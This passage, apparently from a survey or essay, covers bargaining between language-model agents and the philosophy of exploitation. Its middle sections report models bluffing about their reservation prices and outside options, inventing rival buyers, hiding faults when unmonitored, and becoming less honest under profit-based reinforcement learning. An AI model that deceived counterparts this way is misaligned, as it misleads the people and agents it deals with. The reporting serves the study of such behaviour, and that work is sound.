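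Interpreting these results requires separating position from skill. A party's position is what it has before talks begin, such as its outside option, its chips or its ability to wait. Skill is how much better one negotiator does than another would from the same position. Power exploitation is an argument about position. A skilled model can take most of the surplus even when its counterpart needs the deal no more than it does, and a clumsy model can waste a strong position. Researchers must change the model and keep the position the same to measure skill, and do the reverse to measure the value of a position.

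In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) compared how six models bargained. In one game, a proposer and a responder bargained over dividing some resources, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned noticeably more as proposer than the other five models did in that role, averaging 83.35 against GPT-4.1 mini. In a second game, a seller who valued an item at 40 negotiated with a buyer who valued it at 60. Each model played 120 games in each role, and Gemini was the only one that tended to do better than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller but poorly as a buyer.

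Gemini's results come from skill, since it had no better fallback than the other models in the same role. That skill may be largely in choosing a good opening offer. In 100 games between copies of Gemini, the correlation between the opening offer and the final price was 0.91 after adjusting for both sides' valuations, compared with 0.78 for Claude. Both models also favoured round figures, often opening at 50 whatever the item was worth to the seller.

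Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, tested this on a larger scale, with more than 30 models and over 5,000 games. The games involved dividing items, negotiating a treaty and setting a shared budget. They measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. More capable models created more total value for the two sides, but they also extracted more from weaker counterparts. Zhang and colleagues report that play shifts from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models.

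Gaps in capability affected treaty negotiations less than the other two games. Longer reasoning did not reliably get a model a better deal. "Exploitative" here describes how the parties divide the gains, not what they say, so a model could take an unfair share in these games without mentioning that the other side needed it.

### Comparing the two in one experiment

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* allows a direct comparison of skill and position. A buyer and a seller bargain over a supply contract for up to ten rounds, and both have an outside option of zero. Their positions differ in patience. A patient player's payoff shrinks by 10% with each round of delay, while a very impatient player's shrinks by 60%. Both players know both figures, so each knows who loses more by waiting.

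In games between copies of the same model, buyers got 70.9% of the surplus on average when the seller was the impatient side, and 40.2% when the buyer was. Theory predicts 91% and 13%. The models responded to their position in the right direction, but the difference was only about 40% as large as predicted. In the extreme cases, all nine models split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts.

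The researchers also paired different models and reversed their roles, which shows how much skill matters:

| What changed | Buyer's share in each case | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Which side was impatient, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | 67% and 26% | About 40 |
| Which side was impatient, top models of different companies | 80.6% and 46.1% | 34.5 |
| Whether Qwen3-Max or Gemini-3-Pro was the seller | 79.0% and 61.2% | 17.8 |
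| Whether GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2 was the seller | 52.3% and 35.2% | 17.1 |
| Whether GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Pro was the seller | 54.3% and 43.0% | 11.3 |

Position thus had about twice as large an effect as the biggest differences between models. The researchers chose how far apart to set the two sides' patience, and a smaller gap would presumably have reduced this effect. Individual results also varied widely. In games between copies of the same model, patience accounted for only about 14% of the total variation in the buyer's share, though no other factor in that analysis accounted for nearly as much.

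More capable models did not always bargain better. GPT-5.2 did better than the smaller GPT-5-mini in both roles, and held out for longer as a seller. But Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's top model, kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to the other two companies' top models. When it bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 91.4%, perhaps more because the seller gave in than because the buyer was skilful. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82 to 92% of the surplus and did best overall against the other two top models.

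These models used their position much better than those that bargained over the house. They were newer and mostly larger, but the task also differed. Patience was a number that both sides knew and that directly changed their payoffs, whereas the house sellers had only a story about themselves. This result and P-Red's gains in CT-Bench when the states were visible suggest that models use an advantage more readily when it is explicit and affects the score.

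Models could use their bargaining power without words. In one set of 2,160 negotiations, the players could exchange only numerical offers. Removing messages changed the buyer's average share across all models little, and five of the nine models showed no detectable change. The other four did change, but not in a consistent direction. The buyer's share with GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3% without messages, while two Gemini models shifted in favour of the seller. When a model argues from its counterpart's dependence and gets good terms, it might therefore have got the same terms through its offers alone.

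In the house, car and supply-chain experiments, the researchers fixed each side's position before the talks began, so a model could not first make its counterpart more dependent, for example by becoming its only supplier, and then use that dependence to demand better terms. CT-Bench allows this to some extent at a bottleneck, where a player can let its partner pay first.

A principal can, however, change its agent's apparent position through the prompt. In the supply-chain game, the prompt can state a loss from delay that differs from the firm's real loss. The researchers recalculated the sellers' payoffs for a firm that loses 30% with each round. Seven of the nine models earned more on average when the prompts put the seller's loss at only 10%. The buyer had read the same figure and couldn't know it was too low.

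## False claims of independence, and whether counterparts believe them

The other side often finds a negotiator's alternatives as hard to check as the understated loss from delay in the supply-chain game. A speaker who argues from dependence gains little by lying about the listener's alternatives, because the listener usually knows them better. The speaker can gain more by lying about their own independence, because often only they know the truth.

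The lie also takes little effort and carries little risk. A seller with no other buyer can invent one in a sentence, and if the real buyer doesn't believe the claim, the seller can usually still accept the price it would have got without lying.

### When a buyer should pay for a claim it cannot check

Suppose Aruna has no other buyer for her house, but tells Mohan that someone has made her a firm offer of £64,000 and that she will accept it unless he matches it. The house is still worth £50,000 to her and £70,000 to him, and without a rival buyer they would settle on £60,000. Mohan can insist on £60,000, and Aruna will give in if she invented the rival, but he will lose the house if the rival is real.

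| Mohan's response | His gain if the claim is true | His gain if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Pay £64,000 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Insist on £60,000 | £0 | £10,000 |
| Check first, at a cost of c | £6,000 − c | £10,000 − c |

Let p be the probability that the claim is true. Insisting on £60,000 gains Mohan £10,000 × (1 − p) on average, so he should pay £64,000 if p is above 0.4. This threshold is the extra £4,000 Aruna demands divided by the £10,000 he would gain at the ordinary price. A small lie therefore needs much less credibility than a large one, since he should match a claimed offer of £61,000 if p is above 0.1, but one of £69,000 only if p is above 0.9.

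The value of p depends on how many sellers lie. Suppose 30% of sellers in Aruna's position have such an offer, and all of them mention it. If every other seller claimed one too, Mohan would learn nothing from the claim, so p would stay at 0.3 and he should refuse. If only half of the others lied, p would rise to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or 0.46, and he should pay. The lie works as long as fewer than about 64% of the sellers without an offer tell it. But if buyers pay, more of these sellers have a reason to lie, and sellers with real offers become harder to believe.

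Mohan could also check, for instance by asking to speak to the rival, and then pay £64,000 only if the offer was real. Checking is worth at most £2,400 to him, when p is exactly 0.4, so he should never do it if it costs £3,000. At p = 0.9 it is worth only £400, because he would seldom catch a lie. On board 24 of CT-Bench, P-Red accepted a false claim of independence even though checking it required only a comparison of squares and chips.

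### Bluffs, errors and exaggerations

A speaker who bluffs knows that the claim is false and makes it to get better terms, while a speaker who makes an error believes the claim, perhaps after miscounting its chips. An exaggeration overstates something true, as when a seller describes a casual enquiry as a firm offer. The listener can lose the same amount in each case, but the distinction helps predict what a better model would do. Better arithmetic should reduce errors, but it could make bluffs more effective.

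A model's private information is the first thing to examine. If the prompt says there is no other buyer, a claim to have one is false, and the model was given the information that contradicts it. The model may still have misread or forgotten the prompt. Repeating the game would help rule this out, because errors should sometimes hurt the model's bargaining position, while bluffs should nearly always help it.

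Researchers can also have the model record its choice separately from its message. In one environment in *The Point of No Return* (2026), a seller answers a buyer's questions about a listing and picks a labelled action, either disclosing a known problem or concealing it. Researchers can then read the seller's choice from the label instead of inferring it from the wording. In a negotiation, they could ask a model to record its best alternative to a deal before it writes to the other side.

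The model's stated reasoning is more direct evidence. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had models write a short private strategy before each message. In one negotiation, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, was selling a loaf of bread that it could otherwise sell on the market for $1.32. It told the buyer that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time", which was at most an exaggeration. Two rounds later it wrote "I can't go below $2.30", which was false by almost a dollar. In its private notes, it planned to open high and concede slowly, and it described the $2.30 as a way to signal that a deal was close. Nothing in the notes suggests that it mistook $2.30 for its real minimum, so this was probably a bluff.

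Another case is harder to classify. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, studied how models trade when they know more or less about each other. In their bargaining game, a buyer and a seller took turns to propose a price under one of three conditions:

- Least information: each side knew only its own cost or value.
- Coarse information: each side also learned that some price would benefit both.
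- Full information: each side saw the other's exact figure.

Under least information, GPT-5.1 offered $25 for an item worth $26.60 to it. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of $22.40 but replied that "25 is below my cost". In its private reasoning, the seller worked out that $25 would bring a profit of $2.60 and decided to push for more.

This also looks like a bluff, but it could be a mistake. The prompt's response format put the reasoning after the message, so if Sonnet filled in the fields in that order, it may have written the false claim before noticing the error. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example does not establish that Sonnet intended to deceive.

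Sonnet made errors of this kind elsewhere. In 13 negotiations with a copy of itself, it tried to accept a price at which it would lose money, and in 11 of them it wrote in its explanation that it should reject the offer. One buyer accepted a price of $55 for an item it valued at $41.40, then calculated that it would lose $13.60. These attempts occurred in 8 of 90 negotiations with the least information, 5 of 90 with coarse information and none with full information.

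A safeguard blocked all 13 trades, leaving both sides with nothing. It checked whether the accepted price would leave the model worse off than no trade, not whether anyone's statements were true. It would not have protected a buyer who overpaid because of a false cost claim, as long as the price stayed below the buyer's own limit.

### How often models misstate their alternatives

In the house negotiations described earlier, Shah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the strategy used in each turn. By these labels, o4-mini invented an alternative 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5% and people 3%. Models did this more often when the prompts left out the description of the house and the prices of similar ones, possibly because they had fewer facts to support a price.

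An invented alternative can contradict the prompt or fill a gap in it. A model playing a house seller might fill a gap by mentioning another viewing as part of the role. The buyer is misled either way, but improvising a detail is weaker evidence of deliberate deception than denying a fact in the prompt. Shah and colleagues report the overall rates without separating these cases, and they did not test whether the inventions led to better prices.

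Zhu and colleagues counted a wider range of lies in PieArena, where each side's outside option was private. They had GPT-5 read the transcripts together with both sides' instructions and count a lie whenever a negotiator misstated its own outside option or budget, invented facts such as a boss's orders, or misstated a fixed rule. GPT-5 did not count wrong arithmetic about the value of a deal, or vague phrases such as "budget is tight". However, a model that misstated its outside option by mistake would still count as lying.

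Across three scenarios, Google's Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 told 34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 32 and xAI's Grok 4 told 11. Many models lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 23 lies per 100 messages when negotiating over several issues and 50 when negotiating over price alone. For o4-mini, on a high reasoning setting, the rate rose from 6 to 47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiators who have only price to discuss rely on stories about costs, urgency and rival quotes, which the other side can't check.

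The two figures for o4-mini, 7% and 47 per 100 messages, are compatible because Shah and colleagues counted only invented alternatives, while PieArena counted every kind of lie on the list. Both figures also depend on a model's judgement. Zhu and colleagues compared eight judge models and found that they agreed only weakly about lies, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The team chose GPT-5 as their judge because its counts came closest to those of two people who read 96 transcripts, with a correlation of 0.76.

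### Dishonest sellers who sold too cheaply

Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied both the lies models told while bargaining and how their counterparts responded. Copies of the same model bargained over ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and bananas. Each side had a reservation price, the worst price it should accept. According to the prompt, it could always trade at that price on the open market if the talks failed, so a false statement about the reservation price was also a false statement about an outside option.

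In each of up to six rounds, both sides submitted a price and a message at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. There were four conditions, in which both sides, only the buyer, only the seller, or neither side knew the other's reservation price. A side that didn't know the other's reservation price was told only the range it was drawn from. Each of the five models played 80 games in each condition.

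GPT-5.2 then scored the transcripts for honesty and credulity. On the honesty scale, 0 is an outright lie about the reservation price, 1 is misleading without technically lying, 2 is withholding information and 4 is helping the other side even against one's own interest. On the credulity scale, 0 is ignoring or questioning everything, 2 is evaluating claims critically, 3 is tending to trust claims and 4 is trusting the other side even at one's own expense. Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that words such as "lying" and "believing" are metaphors here, not claims about what models really intend.

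| Model | Honesty of the informed side | Credulity of the uninformed side | Uninformed side's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 | 70% / 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 | 69% / 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 | 66% / 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 | 59% / 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 | 58% / 64% |

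In each pair, the first figure comes from games with an uninformed buyer and the second from games with an uninformed seller. The informed side was usually misleading, and the uninformed side was somewhat too trusting. The informed side still got the smaller share of the surplus in all ten cases, although bargaining theory predicts that it will get most of it. The two Claude models had the lowest honesty scores among informed sellers and kept only 28 to 29% of the surplus.

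In their conclusion, Miceli-Barone and colleagues argue that the false claims were not credible enough to move the price, but the uninformed side's extreme opening offers did move it. A seller who knows that the buyer can pay at most $2.64 has little reason to ask for more. A seller who doesn't know this may open at $3.20, and the buyer then concedes towards that figure. This explanation is more convincing than another in the paper, which attributes the uneven prices to deceptive speakers and credulous listeners. That can't be right, since the listeners came out ahead.

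The lies may still have helped, because the informed sides might have done even worse if they had been honest, and no condition required honesty. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also plot each model's honesty against its average gain and find almost no difference in gains. But each model played both sides of every game, so its average had to be close to half the surplus however honest it was.

The bread negotiation shows that a liar can do well in a single game. The seller's false minimum of $2.30 became the final price and gave it 74% of the surplus. Neither side knew the other's reservation price in that game, but the buyer had admitted in its second message that it could buy bread elsewhere for "under $2.65", almost exactly its real limit. That admission may have helped the seller as much as the lie did.

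### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small Alibaba model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and learns to repeat whatever earns a higher reward. The reward was the model's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, and lying earned nothing extra. They used two training methods and tested each against the untrained model.

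Trained buyers lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus, and their honesty scores fell by about 0.35. Trained sellers raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the method, and their scores fell by 0.44 or 0.72. The more aggressive method pushed the average price above the most the buyer should have paid, so buyers lost money on average. That seller's deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points. When copies of one model trained as both buyer and seller, prices shifted towards the seller and more talks failed. In one condition, total gains fell from 90% to 83% of the surplus.

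Profit and dishonesty rose together, but the lies may not have caused the profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues observe that the messages stayed bland while the offers became more extreme. In one game over a bag of salt, a trained seller proposed to "discuss a mutually agreeable deal" and asked for $7.00, although the buyer's limit was $6.17. They settled at $6.50. The untrained seller used nearly the same words but asked for $5.50, and scored 2 for honesty. The trained seller scored 0, which is meant for an outright lie about its minimum, although its first message didn't mention a minimum. Unless it lied in the second round, the judge was reacting to the price, and some of the measured drop in honesty may reflect tougher demands.

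Training one side also affected how trusting the other side appeared. The untrained buyer's credulity rose by 0.46 points when it faced a seller trained with the milder method.

### Whether false claims pay

In PieArena, unlike in the bread and rice negotiations, models that lied more did slightly better. Zhu and colleagues analysed 3,270 multi-issue deals between different models. Each extra lie per message, relative to the opponent, was associated with a share of the surplus about 3.2 percentage points larger. An increase of one standard deviation in lying was associated with a share 1.9 points larger.

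The effect is small, and models that lie more may also bargain differently in other ways. GPT-5 had the largest average share (58%) and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 had the smallest (40%), yet both told about 23 lies per 100 messages. The analysis also leaves out haggling over a single price, where many models lied most.

Lying didn't necessarily damage a model's reputation either. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how suitable each negotiator seemed for repeat business, on criteria including integrity, reliability and conduct. GPT-5.2 had one of the highest lie rates and the best average reputation. Bias towards its own model family could explain only a little of this, since GPT judges raised GPT models' scores by about one point out of 100. A more important reason may be that the judge, like a real counterpart, didn't see the negotiators' private instructions, so it couldn't tell that a claimed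 outside option was false. Negotiators with better reputations than their opponents got smaller shares, perhaps because ultimatums and one-sided demands lowered the rating.

Studies may disagree partly because they examine lies about different things. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), sellers who hid a known transmission fault got higher prices when no monitor was checking them for deception. Hiding a fault changes what the buyer thinks the car is worth, whereas inventing a rival buyer changes only what the buyer thinks the seller will accept, which the buyer can test by making a low offer.

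How much a side gains from private knowledge also depends on who makes the final offer. Erdogan and colleagues ran a two-message version of the game in which one side named a price and the other could only accept or reject it. As sellers, all ten models earned more when they made the offer and only they knew both figures than they did under coarse information. When the buyer made the offer, nine of the ten gained nothing from the same knowledge or did worse. The informed sides in the bread and rice games could not make a final offer until the last round, which may be why their knowledge, and the lies they told to protect it, earned them so little.

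A false claim can also prevent a deal, especially when there is little to divide. After the Sonnet seller lied about its cost, GPT-5.1 reasoned that the cost was "likely somewhat above 25" and raised its offer only to $26. The seller rejected this as below its cost, though accepting would have earned it $3.60. The surplus was only $4.20, so a lie of a few dollars could leave no price that seemed acceptable to both sides. The PieArena analysis covers only signed deals, so it would miss losses like this.

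False claims work less well when the listener has the facts and uses them. In a resource trade with full information, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised its own share from 27% to 93%. The other copy of GPT-5.1 objected and got a more even deal. In another negotiation, GPT-5.1 claimed that no trade could benefit both sides. A Gemini model challenged this and got the exchange with the largest possible total gain.

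## When terms based on dependence are unfair

An argument from dependence is harder to fault when its claims are true. P-Red's claims on board 53 were true, and under the 18–0 contract both players stood to score more than they could alone. If P-Red did something wrong, it wasn't by lying or by leaving P-Blue worse off than before.

Philosophers discuss such cases as exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, which can happen even when the victim gains from the deal. In its main example, a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker would rather pay than die, so both are better off.

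The same example shows why we can't identify the exploiter by asking who gets more of the surplus. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the sale creates a surplus of about $1 million, and the hiker keeps 99.9% of it. By that test, the hiker would be exploiting the seller. Similarly, on Board 53, P-Blue promises everything and receives no promise in return, yet keeps 57 of the 70 points the deal creates.

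The game is useful because its numbers are exact. Nobody suffers when a copy of GPT-4.1 scores 57 points instead of 70, but the same questions arise when each player represents a person.

### Equal scores, equal gains or need

Whether 18 points is too much depends on what a fair contract should equalize. As before, the figures are for a case where P-Blue needs one chip, both players take six-step routes, and P-Blue would otherwise score zero. The last column gives the Gini coefficient, which Wyse and colleagues use to measure inequality. For two players, it is the difference between their scores divided by twice the total, so it ranges from 0 (equal scores) to 0.5 (one player has all the points).

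| Transfer to P-Red | Final scores (P-Red, P-Blue) | Gains (P-Red, P-Blue) | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 70, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 65, 75 | −5, 75 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 70, 70 | 0, 70 | 0 |
| 10 | 75, 65 | 5, 65 | 0.04 |
| 18 | 83, 57 | 13, 57 | 0.09 |
| 40 (above the cap) | 105, 35 | 35, 35 | 0.25 |

If fairness means equal scores, P-Blue paid 13 points too many. If it means equal gains, P-Blue paid 22 too few.

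Either side can appeal to need. The philosophers Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder hold that a deal is fair only if both sides gain enough to meet their basic needs. If P-Blue's basic need is to reach the goal, every contract that gets it there passes this test, including one for 20 points. But if considering need means giving priority to whoever would otherwise have least, it favours a transfer close to 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that meeting needs isn't sufficient for fairness, because one rich person can sell another a yacht at an unfairly low price.

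The agreed contract has a low Gini coefficient of 0.09, but this measure doesn't record which player is ahead. It is the same whether P-Red helps for nothing and loses 5 points or charges 10 and gains 5. It also ignores what each player could have scored alone, which makes the equal-gains contract look far more unequal than the agreed one. If the formula is applied to the promised points instead of the final scores, the 18–0 contract has a Gini of 0.5, the highest possible value for two players.

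This affects how we should read each model's overall results. Llama Maverick had the lowest average Gini, at 0.05, in the version without contracts, where players could only promise to pay for each other's steps. But no model in that version beat both solo scores on an asymmetric board, so P-Red must have finished with 70 points or fewer whenever P-Blue reached the goal. Some of that equality therefore came from independent players who helped and got nothing for it.

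### Equal splits as a shortcut

A negotiator who wants to avoid exploiting anyone might propose an equal split. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, two agents drew on a shared pool of resources such as wood and stone. Each had private projects that required particular combinations of them, and both got nothing if their combined requests exceeded the pool. The researchers knew which allocation would produce the highest combined reward. They ran 720 four-round games with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

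In 12.5% of rounds, both agents asked for identical amounts of a shared resource. Of these rounds, 48.8% (6.1% of all rounds) fell short of the best combined result. The researchers call this "perfunctory fairness". The agents divided the resource evenly instead of finding out what each needed it for. If one project needs mostly wood and another mostly stone, splitting both materials evenly may leave both projects unfinished.

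Equal splits can be wasteful, but these figures don't show that they were worse than the agents' other choices. In the published results, averaged over all pairs of models, about 48% of all rounds fell short of the best combined result, almost the same rate as for equal splits. The researchers also ran 120 games in which GPT-5 mini and Qwen could see each other's projects from the start. Wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%, and the agents earned a larger share of the possible reward (85.3% instead of 79.6%). However, the share of rounds with the best possible result did not improve, so avoiding wasteful equal splits was not enough to find the best plan.

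Neither agent in this experiment had more power than the other. On an asymmetric CT-Bench board, an equal split can also be unfair to the stronger player. A promise of 10 points each, which GPT-4.1 called a "fair contract" on a mutually dependent board, would leave P-Red 5 points worse off on board 53. Wyse and colleagues found that 49% of tile contracts on asymmetric boards assigned each player the same number of tiles. Tile contracts raised P-Blue's average score on those boards by 68% compared with no contract, but made no significant difference to P-Red's.

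### Whether a better fallback deserves better terms

P-Red's argument assumes that a player who can manage alone is entitled to more. The philosopher David Gauthier defended this idea systematically in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that moral rules are constraints that rational people would accept because everyone gains from them. Each person enters the agreement with what they would have had without it, and nobody has reason to accept less. By this reasoning, P-Red is entitled to its 70 points, and the players need to divide only the points they create by cooperating.

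To divide them, Gauthier compared what each side gives up with the most it could have gained. The fair agreement is the one that makes the largest of these relative concessions as small as possible. On board 53, the most P-Red can gain under the cap is 15 points, and the most P-Blue can gain is 70. With a transfer of 18 points, P-Red gives up 2 of its 15 (13%) and P-Blue gives up 13 of its 70 (19%). With a transfer of 17, P-Red gives up 20% and P-Blue 17%. The larger concession is smallest at 18, so of the whole-number transfers allowed, Gauthier's rule gives the one the two copies agreed on. This match is a coincidence that depends on the cap, without which the rule would give 40.

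The main objection is that people who have little to offer get little or nothing, however much they need help. If P-Blue needed four chips, even the largest transfer allowed would only make up for what P-Red gave up. P-Red could not gain from the trade, so Gauthier's rule would not require it to help, even though P-Blue would go from 0 to at least 70 points.

John Rawls objected to a similar argument by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In a lecture published in 1955, Braithwaite imagined two neighbours, Luke and Matthew, who can only practise at the same hour and disturb each other. Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence than both playing at once, while Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both played than neither. Matthew therefore loses less if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's solution gave him 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. Matthew got more evenings only because he minded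 the noise less. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called this difference a threat advantage and denied that it could justify the division.

Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later statement of Rawls's view. Rawls holds that free and equal people can reach a fair agreement only if it excludes the bargaining advantages that build up in a society over time. Otherwise they would share benefits "according to their threat advantage", or by their power, wealth or natural talents.

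Rawls asked what people would choose if they didn't know which position they would occupy. Suppose the two copies of GPT-4.1 had to set the transfer before learning which of them would be P-Red. Each would expect 70 points on average from any deal. If they cared most about the lower score, they would prefer a transfer of 5, which makes the scores equal. But a selfish P-Red would refuse to help for a transfer of 5, so they would do better to choose 6, which leaves P-Red with 71 and P-Blue with 69. This follows Rawls's difference principle, which allows an inequality if it benefits the worst-off.

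However, Rawls was writing about the principles that govern a society's main institutions, not about every sale or contract. Someone could accept his view and still think people may use their outside options within fair institutions. His argument counts against treating P-Red's advantage as a source of entitlement, but it doesn't determine what P-Red should charge for a chip.

### Unfair prices and domination

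Alan Wertheimer's account applies directly to single transactions. Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, explains that Wertheimer compares each side's share with what it would have received in a hypothetical competitive market, regardless of how rich or poor the two sides are. That market excludes undue pressure and unequal information, so a seller in it cannot charge a buyer more for being desperate.

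John Locke drew a similar distinction in the 17th century. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a town with normal supplies, because the higher price was the market price there. But a merchant who normally sold anchors for £100 could not justly charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000. On this view, a landlord may charge the going rent when flats are scarce, but may not charge one applicant more for having nowhere to sleep tonight.

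On board 53, P-Red would finish with nine spare red chips if it took a six-step route of its own colour. In a market with as many P-Reds as P-Blues, where each P-Blue was one chip short, the P-Reds would compete to sell until the price of a chip fell to about 5 points. By Wertheimer's test, the agreed price would then be 13 points too high. But if each P-Red faced twenty P-Blues, chips would be scarce and the price would rise. The verdict therefore depends on which market we imagine, and the board gives no basis for choosing one.

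Vrousalis (2018) raises a different objection in *Exploitation*. He imagines a society where women raise babies for pay and men are scarce. The market is fully competitive, but because there are so many women, they work long hours while men work little and earn high salaries. The prices pass Wertheimer's test, yet the men seem to be exploiting the women.

Vrousalis argues that exploitation is wrong because it involves domination. In a later formulation, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A dominates B by getting B to treat A's power over B as a reason to act, and exploits B when the act enriches A. A bully wants the victim to act because the bully has power, whereas a good doctor, who also has power over patients, helps them act for the sake of their own health.

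A dependence argument fits this description unusually well. In its opening message, P-Red gave its power over P-Blue as the reason P-Blue should pay 20 points. If P-Red had instead asked for 10 points, 5 for the chip and 5 for its trouble, P-Blue could have accepted that reason whatever their relative power. Vrousalis's account therefore lets us criticize the argument itself, whereas the price tests apply only to the result. The account would still count against P-Red if it had demanded 18 points without explanation, since P-Blue would still have paid because it was stuck.

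Richard Arneson replies that using someone's need isn't wrong unless the terms are also unfair. In his example, a sandwich seller profits from the hunger of a customer who would pay nothing if they had brought lunch. If the price is ordinary, it is hard to see what the seller has done wrong. Domination may make unfair terms worse, but judging by this example, the price matters too.

### Harsh terms or no deal

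If P-Red had ignored P-Blue, P-Blue would have scored zero, and few people would call that exploitation. P-Red's harsh terms made both better off, yet P-Red is accused of it. Philosophers state this puzzle as the "nonworseness claim", which holds that if A has a right not to deal with B, then a deal that both accept and benefit from, and that harms nobody else, cannot be morally worse than no deal. A common example is someone who sells generators at inflated prices after a natural disaster. People who sell nothing escape blame, although they do less for the victims.

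Most writers on exploitation reject the claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One way is to deny that A has a right to refuse. If you can save a drowning person with little effort or risk, you have to help, so if you offer to do it for $100,000, you are withholding help you already owe. This argument works well for rescues but less well for ordinary trade, since few people think a homeowner must sell to whoever needs the house most.

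Another reply is that P-Red is free to refuse, but the harsh deal should be compared with a milder one. At a price of 10 points, P-Red would still have gained 5 and P-Blue 65. The cost of helping might justify refusing any deal, but it can't justify the extra 8 points, because P-Red had already agreed to help and a lower price would have covered its cost.

This reply awkwardly implies that if P-Red is willing to help for 18 points but not for 10, it acts permissibly by walking away and wrongly by offering P-Blue 57 points. P-Blue would not want a critic to persuade P-Red to avoid the wrong by refusing. We can still criticize P-Red without wanting to prevent the contract, because whether a deal is wrong and whether others should stop it are separate questions. Wertheimer called the first the "moral weight" of exploitation and the second its "moral force".

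Consent offers a more direct defence of hard bargains. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* presents the argument that people in many standard cases of exploitation give morally valid consent. If valid consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, many of those deals are not wrong. Vrousalis doubts that consent settles the matter, because both sides will normally consent to any price between their limits. P-Blue would have consented to 20 points and to 5, so we can't tell from its agreement which was fair.

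### How the dependence arose

The players on board 53 got their positions by luck, since neither chose its chips or the layout of the squares. In real bargaining, one side may have worked for its advantage or caused the other's weakness.

Vrousalis tests whether effort makes a difference by imagining an ant who works all summer and a grasshopper who lazes about. Without a deal in winter, the ant would have a welfare of 3 and the grasshopper would be miserable at 2. The ant sells food at a very high price, which raises the grasshopper to 3 and the ant to 12. Vrousalis thinks the ant exploits the grasshopper, though someone who judges only whether rewards match what people deserve might see no unfairness, because the ant still has less than it deserves for its work.

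A practical argument on the ant's side is that if others must always sell cheaply to people in trouble, people have less reason to stay out of trouble, and those who were careful end up subsidizing those who weren't. A middle position is that the grasshopper should bear some of the consequences of its idleness, but within limits. The ant could charge more than it would charge a neighbour whose stores had burned down, but it could not take nine of the ten units of welfare that the sale creates.

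The case for terms based on dependence is weakest when the party that benefits created the dependence. Vrousalis imagines two people who each earn 5 from common land. One of them fences it off and hires the other, after which the owner has 100 and the worker 6. A defender could call the deal mutually beneficial because both are better off than before, but Gauthier's theory doesn't have to accept it, because he excluded bargaining positions gained by making others worse off. If the two bargain from their original incomes of 5, equal gains give each of them 53. The dispute is then about whether the worker's fallback is 5 or what they could earn without the job once the land is fenced.

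A bottleneck in CT-Bench raises the same problem on a small scale. If a player demands more points after its partner has spent chips on its steps, it is exploiting a weakness that the partner accepted by keeping its word. If the player had made the same demand before either had moved, the partner could at least have kept its chips.

Some philosophers hold that only past injustice can make a deal based on dependence exploitative. Hillel Steiner argues that A exploits B when A gains more, and B less, than they would have without an earlier injustice. Robert Goodin disagrees because he thinks we must protect vulnerable people whatever made them vulnerable. Matt Zwolinski argues that past injustice isn't enough to make a deal exploitative. If an arsonist burns down a house, a builder who charges the normal price to replace it profits from the crime but doesn't exploit the owner. These arguments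 suggest that a party may charge an ordinary price for help even if the need has an unjust cause, but needs a special reason to charge more.

The rules also affect who becomes dependent. The reviewer of Vrousalis's 2023 book *Exploitation as Domination* welcomes his attention to the economic system, because it explains why people are exploited in the way they are. We could find every contract on an asymmetric CT-Bench board acceptable and still object to rules that favour P-Red each time.

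### Rescue, salvage and unequal bargaining power

Courts have decided such cases, and the closest match to board 53 comes from shipping law. In the English case *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), a ship was drifting towards another in bad weather, and a tug's master offered "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master accepted, but the court later set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200.

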